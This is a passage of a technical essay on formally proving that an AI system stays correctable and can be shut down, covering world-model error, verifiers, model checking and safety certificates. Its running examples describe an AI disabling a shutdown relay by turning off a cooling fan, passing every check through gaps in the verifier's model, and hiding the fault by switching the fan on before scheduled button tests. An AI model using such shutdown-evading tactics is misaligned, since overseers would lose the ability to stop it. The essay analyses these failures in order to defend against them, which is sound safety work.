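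A gatekeeper could still use parts of the design. It can enforce deference without relying on the AI's objectives by withholding every action until the overseer approves it. It could also reject outputs that make the switch less likely to work, or that change the auxiliary measures by more than a set amount. Truthfulness is harder to enforce, but a verifier could check statements made in a restricted language about facts that trusted sensors record.

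If the scores were limits on outputs, no task gain could compensate for a violation, and the AI's patience would not matter. The gatekeeper would still have to use its world model to calculate the effects on the switch and the auxiliary measures. It would also need a rule against selective reports, because the turbine report that leaves out three readings passes all these checks.

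## What errors in the world model do to a proof of corrigibility

A gatekeeper uses its world model to predict how an action would affect the off switch. If the model is wrong, the gatekeeper may approve an action that disables the switch, even if its proof is valid.

### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for the effect of model error, where ε is the largest chance that the model is wrong at any one step and n is the number of steps the proof covers. The result falls quickly the longer a system runs. Over 10,000 steps, we can be only about 37 per cent confident that the proved property holds in the real world if ε is one in 10,000, but 99 per cent confident if ε is one in a million.

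A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. For 99 per cent confidence over a day, its model can be wrong no more than about once in 86 million steps. Ending the AI's permission sooner reduces the number of steps, n, but ten periods of 1,000 steps give the same overall confidence as one of 10,000, unless engineers improve the model between periods.

Model errors do more damage to the influence clause, which limits how much the AI may change the chance that the overseer presses the shutdown button. This clause subtracts one probability from another, and both can be wrong. With an ε of one in a million and 10,000 steps, each probability may be off by about 0.01, so the difference may be off by 0.02. To guarantee that the AI changes the chance of a press by at most 0.05 in reality, the verifier has to prove a limit of 0.03 in the model. With an ε of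 one in 10,000, each probability may be off by 0.63, and no limit proved in the model guarantees anything about the real difference.

The formula also holds only if ε is right for the situations this AI brings about. If engineers estimate ε from records of earlier controllers, the estimate covers only the kinds of things those controllers did.

### Why planning leads towards the errors

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an AI plans, errors in its world model can build up over an imagined course of events, and optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

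Suppose a developer uses a model to compare 1,000 grid controllers, each of which would cost £10,000 a month to run. The model predicts this correctly for 999 of them, but it predicts £9,000 for the last one because it leaves out the wear on a transformer. A search for the cheapest controller will always pick that one, while a random choice would pick it one time in 1,000.

A safety check doesn't stop a search from selecting a controller that looks safe only because the world model is wrong. Suppose 1,000 controllers would save money by overloading a power line. The verifier rejects 999 of them but approves one because of an error in the model. If every safe controller costs more, a search for the cheapest approved controller returns the unsafe one.

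In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier's world model is separate from whatever the AI uses to plan. This makes it easier to say which event counts as a press, but the AI may understand the world better than the verifier does. If both used the same faulty model, the AI could disable the switch only by accident, while pursuing some other benefit. An AI with a more accurate model of its own could see that an action disables the switch, that this would help it finish its task, and that the verifier's model omits this effect.

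Learned models are especially likely to leave out the shutdown switch. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that matters for safety. For example, the state of a shutdown line has no effect on the cost of electricity until someone presses the button, so a model trained only to predict costs is unlikely to represent it.

### A dead switch that passes every check

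The three-step button example shows how such an omission affects a proof. The overseer presses the button with probability 0.1 at each step until she has pressed it, and the machine is off one step later. This time, *press* marks the moment she pushes the button, so an AI can't satisfy the formula just by cutting the line.

A relay passes the signal from the button to the machine. It sits in a cabinet with a cooling fan, which the AI can turn off to save electricity. In the engineers' model, turning off the fan affects only the electricity bill, but in reality the relay then overheats and stops passing the signal until it cools.

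Suppose the AI turns the fan off before the first step. In the model, the machine still stops after every press, and the overseer can still stop it at any time. The AI has done nothing that the model labels as cutting the line. The modeled chance of a press is 0.271, the same as if the AI had left the fan on. The verifier therefore approves the AI on every clause, with a valid proof.

In reality, the switch doesn't work. In 27.1 per cent of runs the overseer presses the button and nothing happens. In the rest she never presses it, and everything she sees agrees with the model. The influence clause is still true in the real world, because she doesn't know about the relay and presses the button as often as before.

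Suppose an earlier controller had turned the fan off at one step in 10,000, and the engineers had estimated ε from its records. The formula would then give 0.9999³, or 99.97 per cent confidence over three steps. But the new AI turns the fan off at the first step, so the model is certain to be wrong there.

### Models that allow too much

Engineers can guard against such errors by letting the model allow more outcomes than the real world does. If they don't know whether the line keeps working when the relay loses its fan, the model can include both possibilities. The verifier will then reject any controller that turns the fan off, because it will find a run in which the overseer presses the button and the machine keeps going.

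A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model with a matching step for every step the real system can take. Every real run then has a counterpart in the model, so anything true of all the model's runs is also true of all the real ones. The model may also contain runs that could never happen. These can make the verifier reject a safe controller, but they can't make it approve one that breaks a rule about all runs. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models on a scale of 0 to 5, and put those formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws at level 4.

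If the model allowed any action by the AI to break the shutdown line, no useful controller could pass verification. Engineers therefore have to examine the actions and rule out this failure in the model for each one they can show is harmless. If they can do this for 450 of a controller's 500 actions, the controller can't use the other 50 and is less useful as a result.

Letting the model allow more than can happen in reality is a safe error only for claims about every run. One check against vacuous truth, P>0[F press], requires that a press be possible. Such a model may include a press that could never happen in reality, perhaps because the button is behind a locked door, and the check would then pass when it should fail.

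### Whose options the model exaggerates

"The overseer can always stop the system" combines both kinds of claim. It means she can do something that stops the system, whatever the AI and the environment do. Giving the AI or the environment extra options in the model makes the claim harder to prove, so that error won't lead us to prove something false, but giving the overseer extra options makes the claim easier to prove and could let us prove it even if it is false in the real world.

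Suppose the AI can cut the line to the shutdown button, but in the model the overseer can also pull the main breaker in the basement. The verifier therefore proves that she can always stop the AI. In reality, a caretaker locks the basement at six, so after that she can't stop the AI if it has cut the line. If the model had instead wrongly let the AI lock the basement, the worst result would have been an unnecessary rejection.

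This complicates the advice to model people as a set of possible behaviours. A proof that the machine stops after every press should cover everything the overseer might do, but a proof that she is able to stop the machine should include only what she can really do. If the model includes a trip to the basement that she can't make, the first proof still holds, but the second may be wrong because it could depend on that trip.

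Alur, Henzinger and colleagues address a similar problem in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. Under older definitions of refinement, a component could count as a correct implementation of its specification while refusing inputs from its environment. A machine that ignored its stop button could qualify, since it would only be doing less than the specification allowed. The paper defines a relation between two systems that lets an implementation restrict its own choices but not those of its environment.

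Their relation, *alternating simulation*, can be defined as a game between a challenger and a defender. If we want to carry the overseer's powers over from the model to the real world, each round has four moves:

1. The challenger picks one of the overseer's options in the model.
2. The defender picks an option that she has in the real world to match it.
3. The challenger picks a way in which the AI and everything else could really respond.
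4. The defender picks a response in the model that leads to a state with the same labels.

The relation holds if the defender can keep matching the challenger's moves forever. In the basement example, the challenger picks "pull the breaker" and the defender has no real option that matches. In the fan example, the challenger picks "push the button", which the defender can match. The challenger then picks the real outcome in which the relay has overheated and the machine keeps running, and the model has no matching outcome. The defender loses in both cases, so the game reveals both errors.

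Alur and colleagues consider statements about what the overseer can enforce, written in a large part of alternating-time temporal logic. They prove that the relation holds exactly when every such statement that is true in the model is also true in the world. Because the game matches the two systems step by step, this includes statements with deadlines. But their systems have no probabilities, so the result covers "she can stop it within ten steps" but not "she can stop it with probability 0.999".

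The full clause also requires that she keep this power in every situation, whatever anyone does, including her, so the model has to include everything she might do. Engineers can meet both demands with one model if they assume she can rely on only the few stopping actions they have checked, and treat anything else she does as an event that may or may not happen. The model could then include the basement breaker among those actions only if someone had made sure she could reach it at any hour.

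A computer can check the relation between two finite systems in polynomial time, and Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath later worked on speeding this up in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (2012). But a program can compare the model only with another description, such as the building's wiring diagrams, so someone still has to inspect the building to check that the diagrams are right.

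### Errors that leave shutdown intact

Alternating simulation either holds or fails, so when it fails, it doesn't show whether the model is nearly right or badly wrong. Gunter and colleagues instead measure how far apart two environments are, and ask whether an agent that shuts down in one will also shut down in the other.

The first result covers agents whose policies are close to the best possible for a known reward function. Two states count as close if they give similar rewards and taking the same action in both leads, with similar probabilities, to states that are also close. Suppose every policy that scores within 2 points of the best shuts down after at most 50 steps on average. Then in any similar enough environment, every policy within 1 point of the best shuts down after at most 51 steps on average.

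This requires that no state in the new environment closely resembles shutdown without being shutdown. Suppose the machine has a standby mode in which it does nothing but has a one-in-1,000 chance of waking up at each step. An overseer who watches it for 100 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing happen. Gunter and colleagues construct an example in which routes that used to lead to shutdown lead to such a state instead. They can make the two environments as similar as they like by making the chance of waking small enough, but no near-optimal policy in the new one ever shuts down. Engineers who wanted to use the theorem would therefore have to remove any standby mode from which the machine could wake itself, however rarely.

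Their other result concerns agents with a fixed policy that changes only gradually with its input, as in a language model. A state here combines the network's internal representation of its input with facts about the world that the network can't see. Gunter and colleagues prove that the probability of eventually shutting down can't drop suddenly when the environment changes slightly. For small enough changes, the drop is less than the size of the change multiplied by

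(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time. For an agent with a one-in-100 chance of shutting down at each step and a single safe state, λ is 0.99 and the multiplier is 100 × 101 = 10,100, so a change of one in a million can lower the probability of shutdown by at most about 0.01. The size of a change is the total over every state and action, so slight errors can add up to a large change in a big model.

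The relay error is far outside the range of this theorem. When the AI turns off the fan, the model assigns probability 1 to the relay working, but the relay is certain to be dead. This single error counts as a change of 2, which would put the limit on the drop at 20,200. So the stability results are useful when a model has all the right parts and slightly wrong numbers, but not when a part is missing.

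Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect this problem to grow with capability, because a more capable language model can better distinguish tests from real use, so its representations of the two will be further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance directly.

### Bounds when nobody knows the true model

To use any of these results, engineers need to know something about how their model differs from the truth. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a limit on the risk of harm when the true model is unknown. They assign a prior probability to each theory in a list, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as observations come in.

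Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the member who is right may be in the minority. If it always adopts the most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the risk. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's probability by the risk it predicts, choose the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's predicted risk as the upper limit on the risk.

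Suppose the gatekeeper has three theories about turning off the fan, and "harm" means that the switch fails when the overseer needs it:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted risk of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fan makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The relay sometimes overheats | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The relay always overheats | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The probability-weighted average risk is about 2.9 per cent, so a gatekeeper that used this average with a limit of 5 per cent would let the AI turn the fan off. Bengio and colleagues' method instead selects the middle theory, which predicts a risk of 20 per cent, so the gatekeeper would block the action.

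But if the relay always overheats, 20 per cent is still much too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that when the observations are independent samples from the true distribution, after enough of them the chosen theory's prediction will never again be lower than the true risk. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough. They also cover observations that depend on one another, and note that a tighter bound is generally less likely to hold.

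The true theory must also have a prior probability above zero. If nobody has thought of the fan, every theory on the list predicts a low risk, and more evidence won't add the missing theory. When the true theory isn't on the list, the probabilities can settle on whichever theories best predict the observations, and all of those may leave out the fan.

Even if the true theory is on the list, the evidence may not distinguish it from the others. As long as every controller leaves the fan on, the three theories predict the same observations, so years of records would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no two theories give the same distribution of observations. For that assumption to hold here, someone would have to turn the fan off and press the button.

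Error is also difficult to measure in learned world models. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes research in which an agent learns a simplified model and a measure of how far that model departs from the real environment. A verifier could then certify that the agent meets its specification in the model and that the model is accurate to within a stated error. He writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed distribution of data or an environment that the agent has fully explored.

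Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, which appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the model's data doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. He proposes updating the error estimate as the robot gathers data, and having the verifier mark such routes as uncertified.

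He also describes *safe policy improvement*, a method that keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is certified to be an improvement under all of them. Existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Researchers have proved similar guarantees for deep learning, but he says this work does not yet provide practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

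Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda, so it gives no evidence that the whole scheme works. But marking actions as uncertified would suit a shutdown switch well. The gatekeeper would forbid turning off the fan until someone had tested the button with the fan off, even if the model predicted no problem. The gatekeeper would need a record of which actions people had tested, but no theory of how heat affects relays.

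### When correction is needed most

People mainly need to stop or correct an AI when something has gone wrong, often because the specification or the world model contains a mistake. But the proof that they can do so relies on the same specification and model, so the guarantee may fail when they need it. This is the most serious objection to proving corrigibility within a world model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model is accurate with probability 0.99. If it is accurate, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that people will need to correct the AI this year. If it is wrong, the chance is one in two. The overall probability of needing a correction is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, of which 0.005 comes from cases where the model is wrong. So if people do need to correct the AI, there is an 83 per cent chance that the proof relies on a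 wrong model.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every mistake in the model as fatal to the proof. A model that is wrong about the demand for electricity can still be right about the relay. A mistake in the specification, such as leaving out a limit on power cuts to one district, needn't affect the proof that the controller stops on command. The result depends on how often the fault that makes people want to stop the AI also prevents them from stopping it. If only one in 20 of the model errors that call for a correction also affected the shutdown mechanism, the 83 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent.

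Such overlap is hard to estimate when the AI can look for weaknesses. A bad goal makes correction necessary and also gives the AI a reason to look for the fan, which it may find if it understands the building more accurately than the model describes it. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated, so developers can overlook routes that agents find.

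Engineers can guard against some errors in the world model by proving that the specification holds for every model in a set. This works well when they know which quantities are uncertain. For example, they can prove that a car stops in time for every braking rate between 2 and 6 metres per second squared, a range that includes wet roads. The method helps much less with a mechanism that nobody has considered, because every model in the set will omit it. To cover such mechanisms, the set would have to allow that any untested action might disable the shutdown switch, which would again make the system less useful.

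*Monitoring* can reveal that the model is wrong while the system is running, so that a backup controller can take over. But the dead relay causes no visible discrepancy until someone presses the button, so the monitor has to include tests of the button. Suppose the overseers test it once a day and need it for a real shutdown about once in 3,000 days. A relay that fails at random then stays dead for at most a day before they notice, and the chance that they need it during that time is about one in 3,000. An AI that knows when the test will take place can keep the failure hidden for much longer by turning the fan on shortly before the test and off again afterwards.

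A better design would send a steady current through the relay and stop the machine whenever the current disappears. The machine would then stop when the relay overheats, so the model's error would cause an unnecessary shutdown instead of disabling the switch. This still fails if the heat welds the relay's contacts together, since the current would keep flowing after someone presses the switch. The monitor and the backup must also not rely on the failed assumption. Wang and colleagues note that parts of a system that share data and internal representations can fail together.

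Engineers can also limit the proof to well-understood hardware. If a full proof of corrigibility depends on 200 independent assumptions, each 99.9 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 82 per cent. A proof that a chip stops without a fresh licence might depend on ten of those assumptions, and the chance that all ten are true is 99 per cent. This proof would still hold if the model were wrong about electricity demand, the AI's goals or human psychology.

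Hardware proofs still depend on facts about the particular device. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough for safety, because the outcome also depends on initial conditions. For a chip, these include whether the factory built it as designed. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the specification require the system to stay within conditions where our physical theories are known to be accurate.

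The same precaution would help with the relay. If the manufacturer guarantees it only up to 60 °C, the specification can require the cabinet to stay below that temperature. Provided the model included the cabinet's temperature, the verifier would then reject turning off the fan, even if nobody had worked out how heat could disable the switch.

This is a good answer for the duty to stop on command, because engineers can make that duty depend on a few parts they can test. It doesn't work for the influence clause, because no hardware can measure whether the overseer would have pressed the button if the AI had behaved differently. If the AI turned out to be far more persuasive than the engineers assumed, people would have a strong reason to stop it, but the same mistaken assumption would invalidate the proof that it hadn't influenced their decision.

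## What a verifier can decide and how large a system it can check

Even with an accurate world model, a verifier may be unable to produce the proof. For some questions about shutdown, no method always gives an answer. For others, a method exists but would take too long to run. Current tools can answer only a limited range of these questions.

### Agents whose safety no program can decide

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi considers an attack that rewrites the agent and may remove its five ranked objectives. The verifier then has to check an arbitrary program. Proposition 4 states that no program can correctly determine, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

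The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a program H could predict, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. We could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program, so no such H can exist.

Nayebi builds an agent around an arbitrary program P. The agent runs P, and if P halts, it takes one forbidden action, such as disabling its off switch. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent violates corrigibility exactly when P halts, so a program that could always tell safe agents from unsafe ones would solve the halting problem. For example, P could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Whether the agent ever disables its switch then depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled in more than 250 years.

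The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every agent, but it allows proofs about particular agents. An engineer can prove that a thermostat with no connection to the off switch never disables the switch, and Nayebi's Theorem 1 is a proof about one design. A verifier may also return "not proved", so a gatekeeper that rejects every agent it cannot prove safe never has to solve the halting problem. It will reject some safe agents, but losing the agent that tests Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would matter little.

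Engineers can often avoid analysing a hacked agent. If the gate stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved program, it can block any program with a different fingerprint. This is harder for an agent that keeps learning, because its parameters change as it runs. Either the proof must cover every change that learning could make, or each new version needs its own proof.

Corollary 1 extends the result to verifiers that get help, for example from a debate in which two AIs argue in front of a judge, who may learn more from the exchange than he could work out alone. Nayebi treats such a protocol as an oracle, a source of answers that programs can consult. He then uses a theorem Emil Post published in 1944, which shows that no program with an oracle can solve the halting problem for programs with the same oracle. Therefore, no verifier that relies on such a protocol can decide the safety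 of every agent that can consult the same protocol.

Nayebi also ranks the question's difficulty on a scale that counts alternations between "there is" and "for every". He places the set of unsafe agents among the sets whose definitions begin with "for every", but in his proof, the set of safe agents has that form. An agent is safe if, for every length of time, no run of that length contains a violation. The question is undecidable despite this error, but the error reverses what a search can establish. A verifier that examines longer and longer runs of an ordinary program will eventually find a violation if one is possible, but will search forever if the agent is safe.

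### What a finite horizon changes

The search is guaranteed to end if the AI's permission expires after a fixed number of steps and each step has a finite number of possible outcomes. A verifier can then list every possible run and check each one for a violation.

Proposition 5 makes the much stronger claim that a verifier using random choices can decide whether an agent has zero chance of a violation within the horizon. The verifier can do this, according to the proposition, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the agent and without learning the agent's private data. Nayebi calls short horizons a "decidable island", by which he means runs of thousands of tokens, the length that testers use when they try to provoke bad behaviour.

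His method simulates the agent many times. Each simulation counts as 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and random noise hides the contribution of any one person's data. The verifier averages the results and classifies the agent as safe if the average is below one quarter.

This test does not decide the question in the proposition. An agent that disables its switch in one run out of ten would average about 0.1 and pass, although its chance of a violation is not zero. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because an agent might disable its switch only when it receives one particular 20-digit number. At a billion random tests a second, a tester would need about 3,000 years on average to find that number. A fast method that worked for every such agent would also solve a huge class of search problems, called NP, for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.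 The finite horizon makes the question decidable, but deciding it may take too long to be practical.

Sampling is more useful for a clause that tolerates some failures. If a simulated machine stops in time after each of 3,000 presses, we can be 95 per cent confident that it does so with probability at least 0.999. The number of simulations needed does not depend on how complicated the machine is. But the conclusion covers only presses that arise in the same way as the simulated ones.

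The privacy claim also needs qualification. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In Nayebi's protocol, the party with the secret sends no messages, and the verifier runs the test itself. The verifier therefore needs access to the agent, or a trusted party who will run the agent and return the noisy results. According to Ammann, more research is needed on certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. She adds that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them.

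### Model checking and the growth in states

A model checker is a program that tests a formula against every state of a model. The shutdown formula requires that after every press, the machine is off within k steps with probability at least 0.999. A four-state model is enough to show the calculation.

At each step, a working machine's shutdown button is pressed with probability 0.1. After a press, the controller registers the command with probability 0.99 and the machine starts shutting down. Otherwise, the controller tries again at the next step. At each step while it is shutting down, the machine turns off with probability 0.98, and it then stays off.

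The model checker works backwards from *off*. With one step left, the chance of being off in time is 0.98 for a machine that is winding down and 0 for one that has just received a press, because it has to wind down first. With two steps left, the chance after a press is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. Each row of the table needs only the row above it:

| Steps left | Chance from winding down | Chance from press |
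|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.9702 |
| 3 | 0.999992 | 0.9993 |

The last entry is 0.99 × 0.9996 + 0.01 × 0.9702. The machine therefore meets a deadline of three steps and fails a deadline of two. For the rest of the formula, the checker only has to list every *press* state the machine can reach and confirm that each one meets the threshold. If the AI could choose between several actions, the checker would use the action with the lowest chance at every step, so the result would hold for any policy.

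The arithmetic is easy, but the number of states multiplies with every variable. Recording whether the shutdown line is intact doubles the four states to eight, and recording whether the backup controller is ready makes 16. Adding ten temperature bands for the relay cabinet makes 160, and adding a hundred levels of electricity demand makes 16,000. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, and storing one number for each takes about 9 gigabytes. Forty variables take about 9 terabytes. A hundred variables would take about 10³¹ bytes, far more than all the computers in the world can store. Model checkers can compress models with a regular structure, but a realistic world model may not have one.

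A verifier can save space by building only the states that a particular AI can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects reinforcement learning to a model checker called Storm. The tool can run a neural network on each state to find which action it would choose, then add only the states that may follow from that action. If the network never turns off the relay's cooling fan, the model needs no states in which the fan is off.

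*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this approach with building the whole decision process. The whole process has more states and transitions, so building it runs out of memory sooner, and checking it gives only bounds on what the trained policy does. The smaller model can be wrong when a network chooses its actions at random. If the tool follows only the most probable action in each state, it will miss that a policy cuts the shutdown line 1 per cent of the time.

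*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies COOL-MC to decisions about treating sepsis in intensive care. The model has hundreds of states, few enough to check in full, and the tool labels them automatically from rules that the user writes. Engineers could define the labels *press* and *off* in the same way. According to the paper, larger environments have too many states to analyze exhaustively.

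### The dispute over realistic world models

When Dalrymple published his list of AI safety problems in 2023, a commenter doubted that model checking could work for his plan even in principle, because the world model would have far too many states and actions for a tool like COOL-MC. Users could stop checking when they ran out of time and money, but they would miss some combinations of state and action. They could instead merge similar states, but the result would then depend on how well they had merged them.

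Dalrymple agreed with much of this but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a finite calculation can give sound bounds on probabilities even when the model has a continuous state space. He pointed to a technique that merges states into blocks and replaces each transition probability with an interval that contains the true values. The bounds may be too loose to justify trusting the AI's proposed policy, in which case the policy is never deployed.

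Suppose a relay has to pass the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.999. Engineers merge all cabinet temperatures from 40 to 60 °C into one block, in which the probability ranges from 0.95 to 0.9999. The verifier has to assume 0.95, so it rejects every controller that lets the cabinet reach 40 °C. The engineers then split the block at 50 °C and find that the probability is at least 0.9995 in the cooler half. The verifier now accepts a controller that keeps the cabinet below 50 °C. Merging of this kind is a sound abstraction, so it can make the verifier reject a safe controller but never accept an unsafe one.

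This resolves the concern about soundness, provided the intervals are correct, but the check can still require a lot of computation. With 20 variables, halving the width of the blocks in every direction multiplies their number by about a million. Dalrymple said he did not expect existing methods to scale well. He hoped powerful AI would find proofs that combine several kinds of argument, and he thought the hard part was developing a framework for building large world models out of smaller ones. In the same discussion, he gave his whole plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

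Three years later, the framework is still a goal. In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann aims for a modelling language that does not require a finite number of states or even of variables. So the commenter was right about the tools of the time, and nobody has yet shown whether Dalrymple's remedy works for a world model as large as he intended.

### Certificates for neural controllers

A certificate can prove something about infinitely many states without listing them. The simplest kind is a barrier function, which assigns each state a number. The number must be below a chosen threshold in every starting state and above it in every unsafe state, and every step from a state below the threshold must lead to another state below it. By induction, the system always stays below the threshold and so never reaches an unsafe state.

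The relay cabinet has a simple barrier. Suppose that with the fan on, a temperature of T °C becomes 0.9T + 5 one step later. The cabinet starts at 40 °C or below, and the relay is reliable up to 60 °C. The temperature can serve as the barrier function, with the line at 50 °C. If T is at most 50, the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. This one calculation covers every temperature at or below the line, for any number of steps. Now suppose that with the fan off, the rule is 0.9T + 8. The check fails because the cabinet goes from 50 °C to 53 °C in one step, and after four steps it is above 60 °C.

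Real systems rarely have such an obvious barrier, so researchers train a neural network to be one. Training pushes the network to meet the conditions at sample states, and a verifier then has to establish that they hold everywhere in between. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify this check as the main bottleneck, limiting both the size of the network and the number of variables in the system. They divide the states into small regions and calculate simple upper and lower limits on the network's output and slope in each one. If even the worst values within those limits meet the conditions, the whole region passes. Otherwise the program splits the region and tries again.

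A *control barrier function* defines a set of states from which some available control action always keeps the system safe. This set closely resembles the recoverable states that Dalrymple's gatekeeper uses to determine when the backup controller must take over.

A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a function that serves as a certificate for a system involving chance. It proves that, with at least a given probability, the system will reach a target and avoid unsafe states on the way. For a probability of 0.999, the function must be at most 1 at the start, at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, and never negative. Its value must also fall on average at each step until the system reaches the target. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. By the same reasoning, the system has at most a one-in-1,000 chance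 of reaching an unsafe state. Because the average keeps falling, the system also cannot run forever without reaching the target.

*VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual way to produce these certificates. A learner proposes a network, a verifier looks for states where the conditions fail, and the learner trains on those states until the verifier finds none. Some recent papers train the controller along with its certificate.

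The running example in *VeRecycle* has two variables, the coordinates of a moving agent. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for several systems, including a chaotic one with three variables and random disturbances. The paper requires a success probability of 0.95, which allows 50 times as many failures as the 0.999 in the shutdown formula.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659 in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. Splitting each of 1,000 variables into just two bands would produce about 10³⁰¹ combinations. They avoid checking most of the state space by using *monotone* systems, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. For example, more cars on one road never lead to fewer cars on another. The verifier therefore checks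 only the extreme corners of selected regions. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables.

| Source | System | Variables | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeRecycle* | Moving agent | 2 | Reaching a target safely, with chance |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | Chaotic system | 3 | Reaching a target safely with probability 0.95 |
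| Alavi and colleagues | Traffic network | 1,000 | Avoiding unsafe states, monotone systems only |
| Alavi and colleagues | Oscillator network | 13,659 | Avoiding unsafe states, monotone systems only |

The large figures depend on the special structure. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the limits obtained that way can be too loose to prove anything useful. Alavi and colleagues also require that if a state is unsafe, every state with higher values is unsafe too. This assumption suits temperatures and traffic jams but is much less natural for a building full of computers, people and locked doors.

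### Which shutdown clauses these methods can check

A reach-avoid certificate fits the duty to stop well. The starting states are those in which a press has just arrived, and the target is *off*. To include the deadline, engineers add a counter to the model and mark as unsafe any state in which the machine is still running after the counter has passed k. The same method covers the rule that the system must be off by time T. A barrier function is enough for the rule that the AI never cuts the shutdown line, with the AI's act of cutting it marked as unsafe.

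The overseer's ability to stop the system is harder to certify because she chooses some actions and the AI chooses others. Alavi and colleagues treat inputs either as controls, for which the proof needs only one good choice, or as disturbances, for which it must cover every choice. The ability clause needs both at once, with the overseer's actions as controls and the AI's as disturbances. Researchers can solve such games on small finite models, but a large example with a neural certificate would be a considerable advance on the examples above.

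The influence clause compares two policies, so a certificate about a single system cannot express it directly. Engineers could run two copies of the model side by side, one with the AI and one with the baseline, and give both the same weather, equipment faults and overseer. They would mark as unsafe any state in which the overseer has pressed the button in only one copy. If a certificate showed that the probability of reaching such a state is at most 0.05, the AI could change the chance of a press by at most 0.05.

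Proving a property of a model twice the size takes more computation, but the larger obstacle is that a certificate needs a rule for what happens next. For the cabinet, the rule is a line of arithmetic. For non-manipulation, the rule would have to predict how the overseer's beliefs change after every report the AI might write. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. A well-designed certificate might cover them all if people's reactions followed a known pattern, as traffic does. Nobody has such a pattern, so a faster verifier would not help.

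### Machine-written proofs

AI may greatly reduce the work of proving the clauses that engineers can write down. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand has historically scaled badly with system size. She also cites a test in which an AI model reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. She is concerned that AI now writes software much faster than people can verify it.

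Machines have also become much better at writing the proofs. In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on a system that reasons formally at the level of mathematical olympiads. By late 2026, AI systems were also writing machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results. This success in mathematics does not show that they can verify a power grid. Ammann warns that a conventional proof about a neural controller for a grid may be intractable. She sees neural certificates as a promising alternative, because an AI can do the hard work of finding a certificate and a small trusted program can check it.

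If this succeeds, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", as Ammann puts it. The checker cannot detect that *press* marks the wrong event, or that the model gives the overseer a key she doesn't have. If an assumption is mistaken, having an AI prove more theorems from it adds no protection. Ammann therefore funds tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

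### Finding a system that passes

When a verifier checks an AI's outputs, the result does not depend on how the AI came to produce them. *Training with Hard Constraints*, for instance, verifies a pendulum controller that other researchers had already trained. Developers therefore do not have to train an AI to be corrigible. A grid controller that learned only to save money can pass every shutdown clause if nothing it does within the model violates one.

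Someone still has to find a policy that is both useful and provable. A controller that never acts is easy to verify but useless, and one trained without regard to the proof may fail in ways that are hard to repair. Delgrange calls training first and verifying afterwards "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" when goals and environments keep changing.

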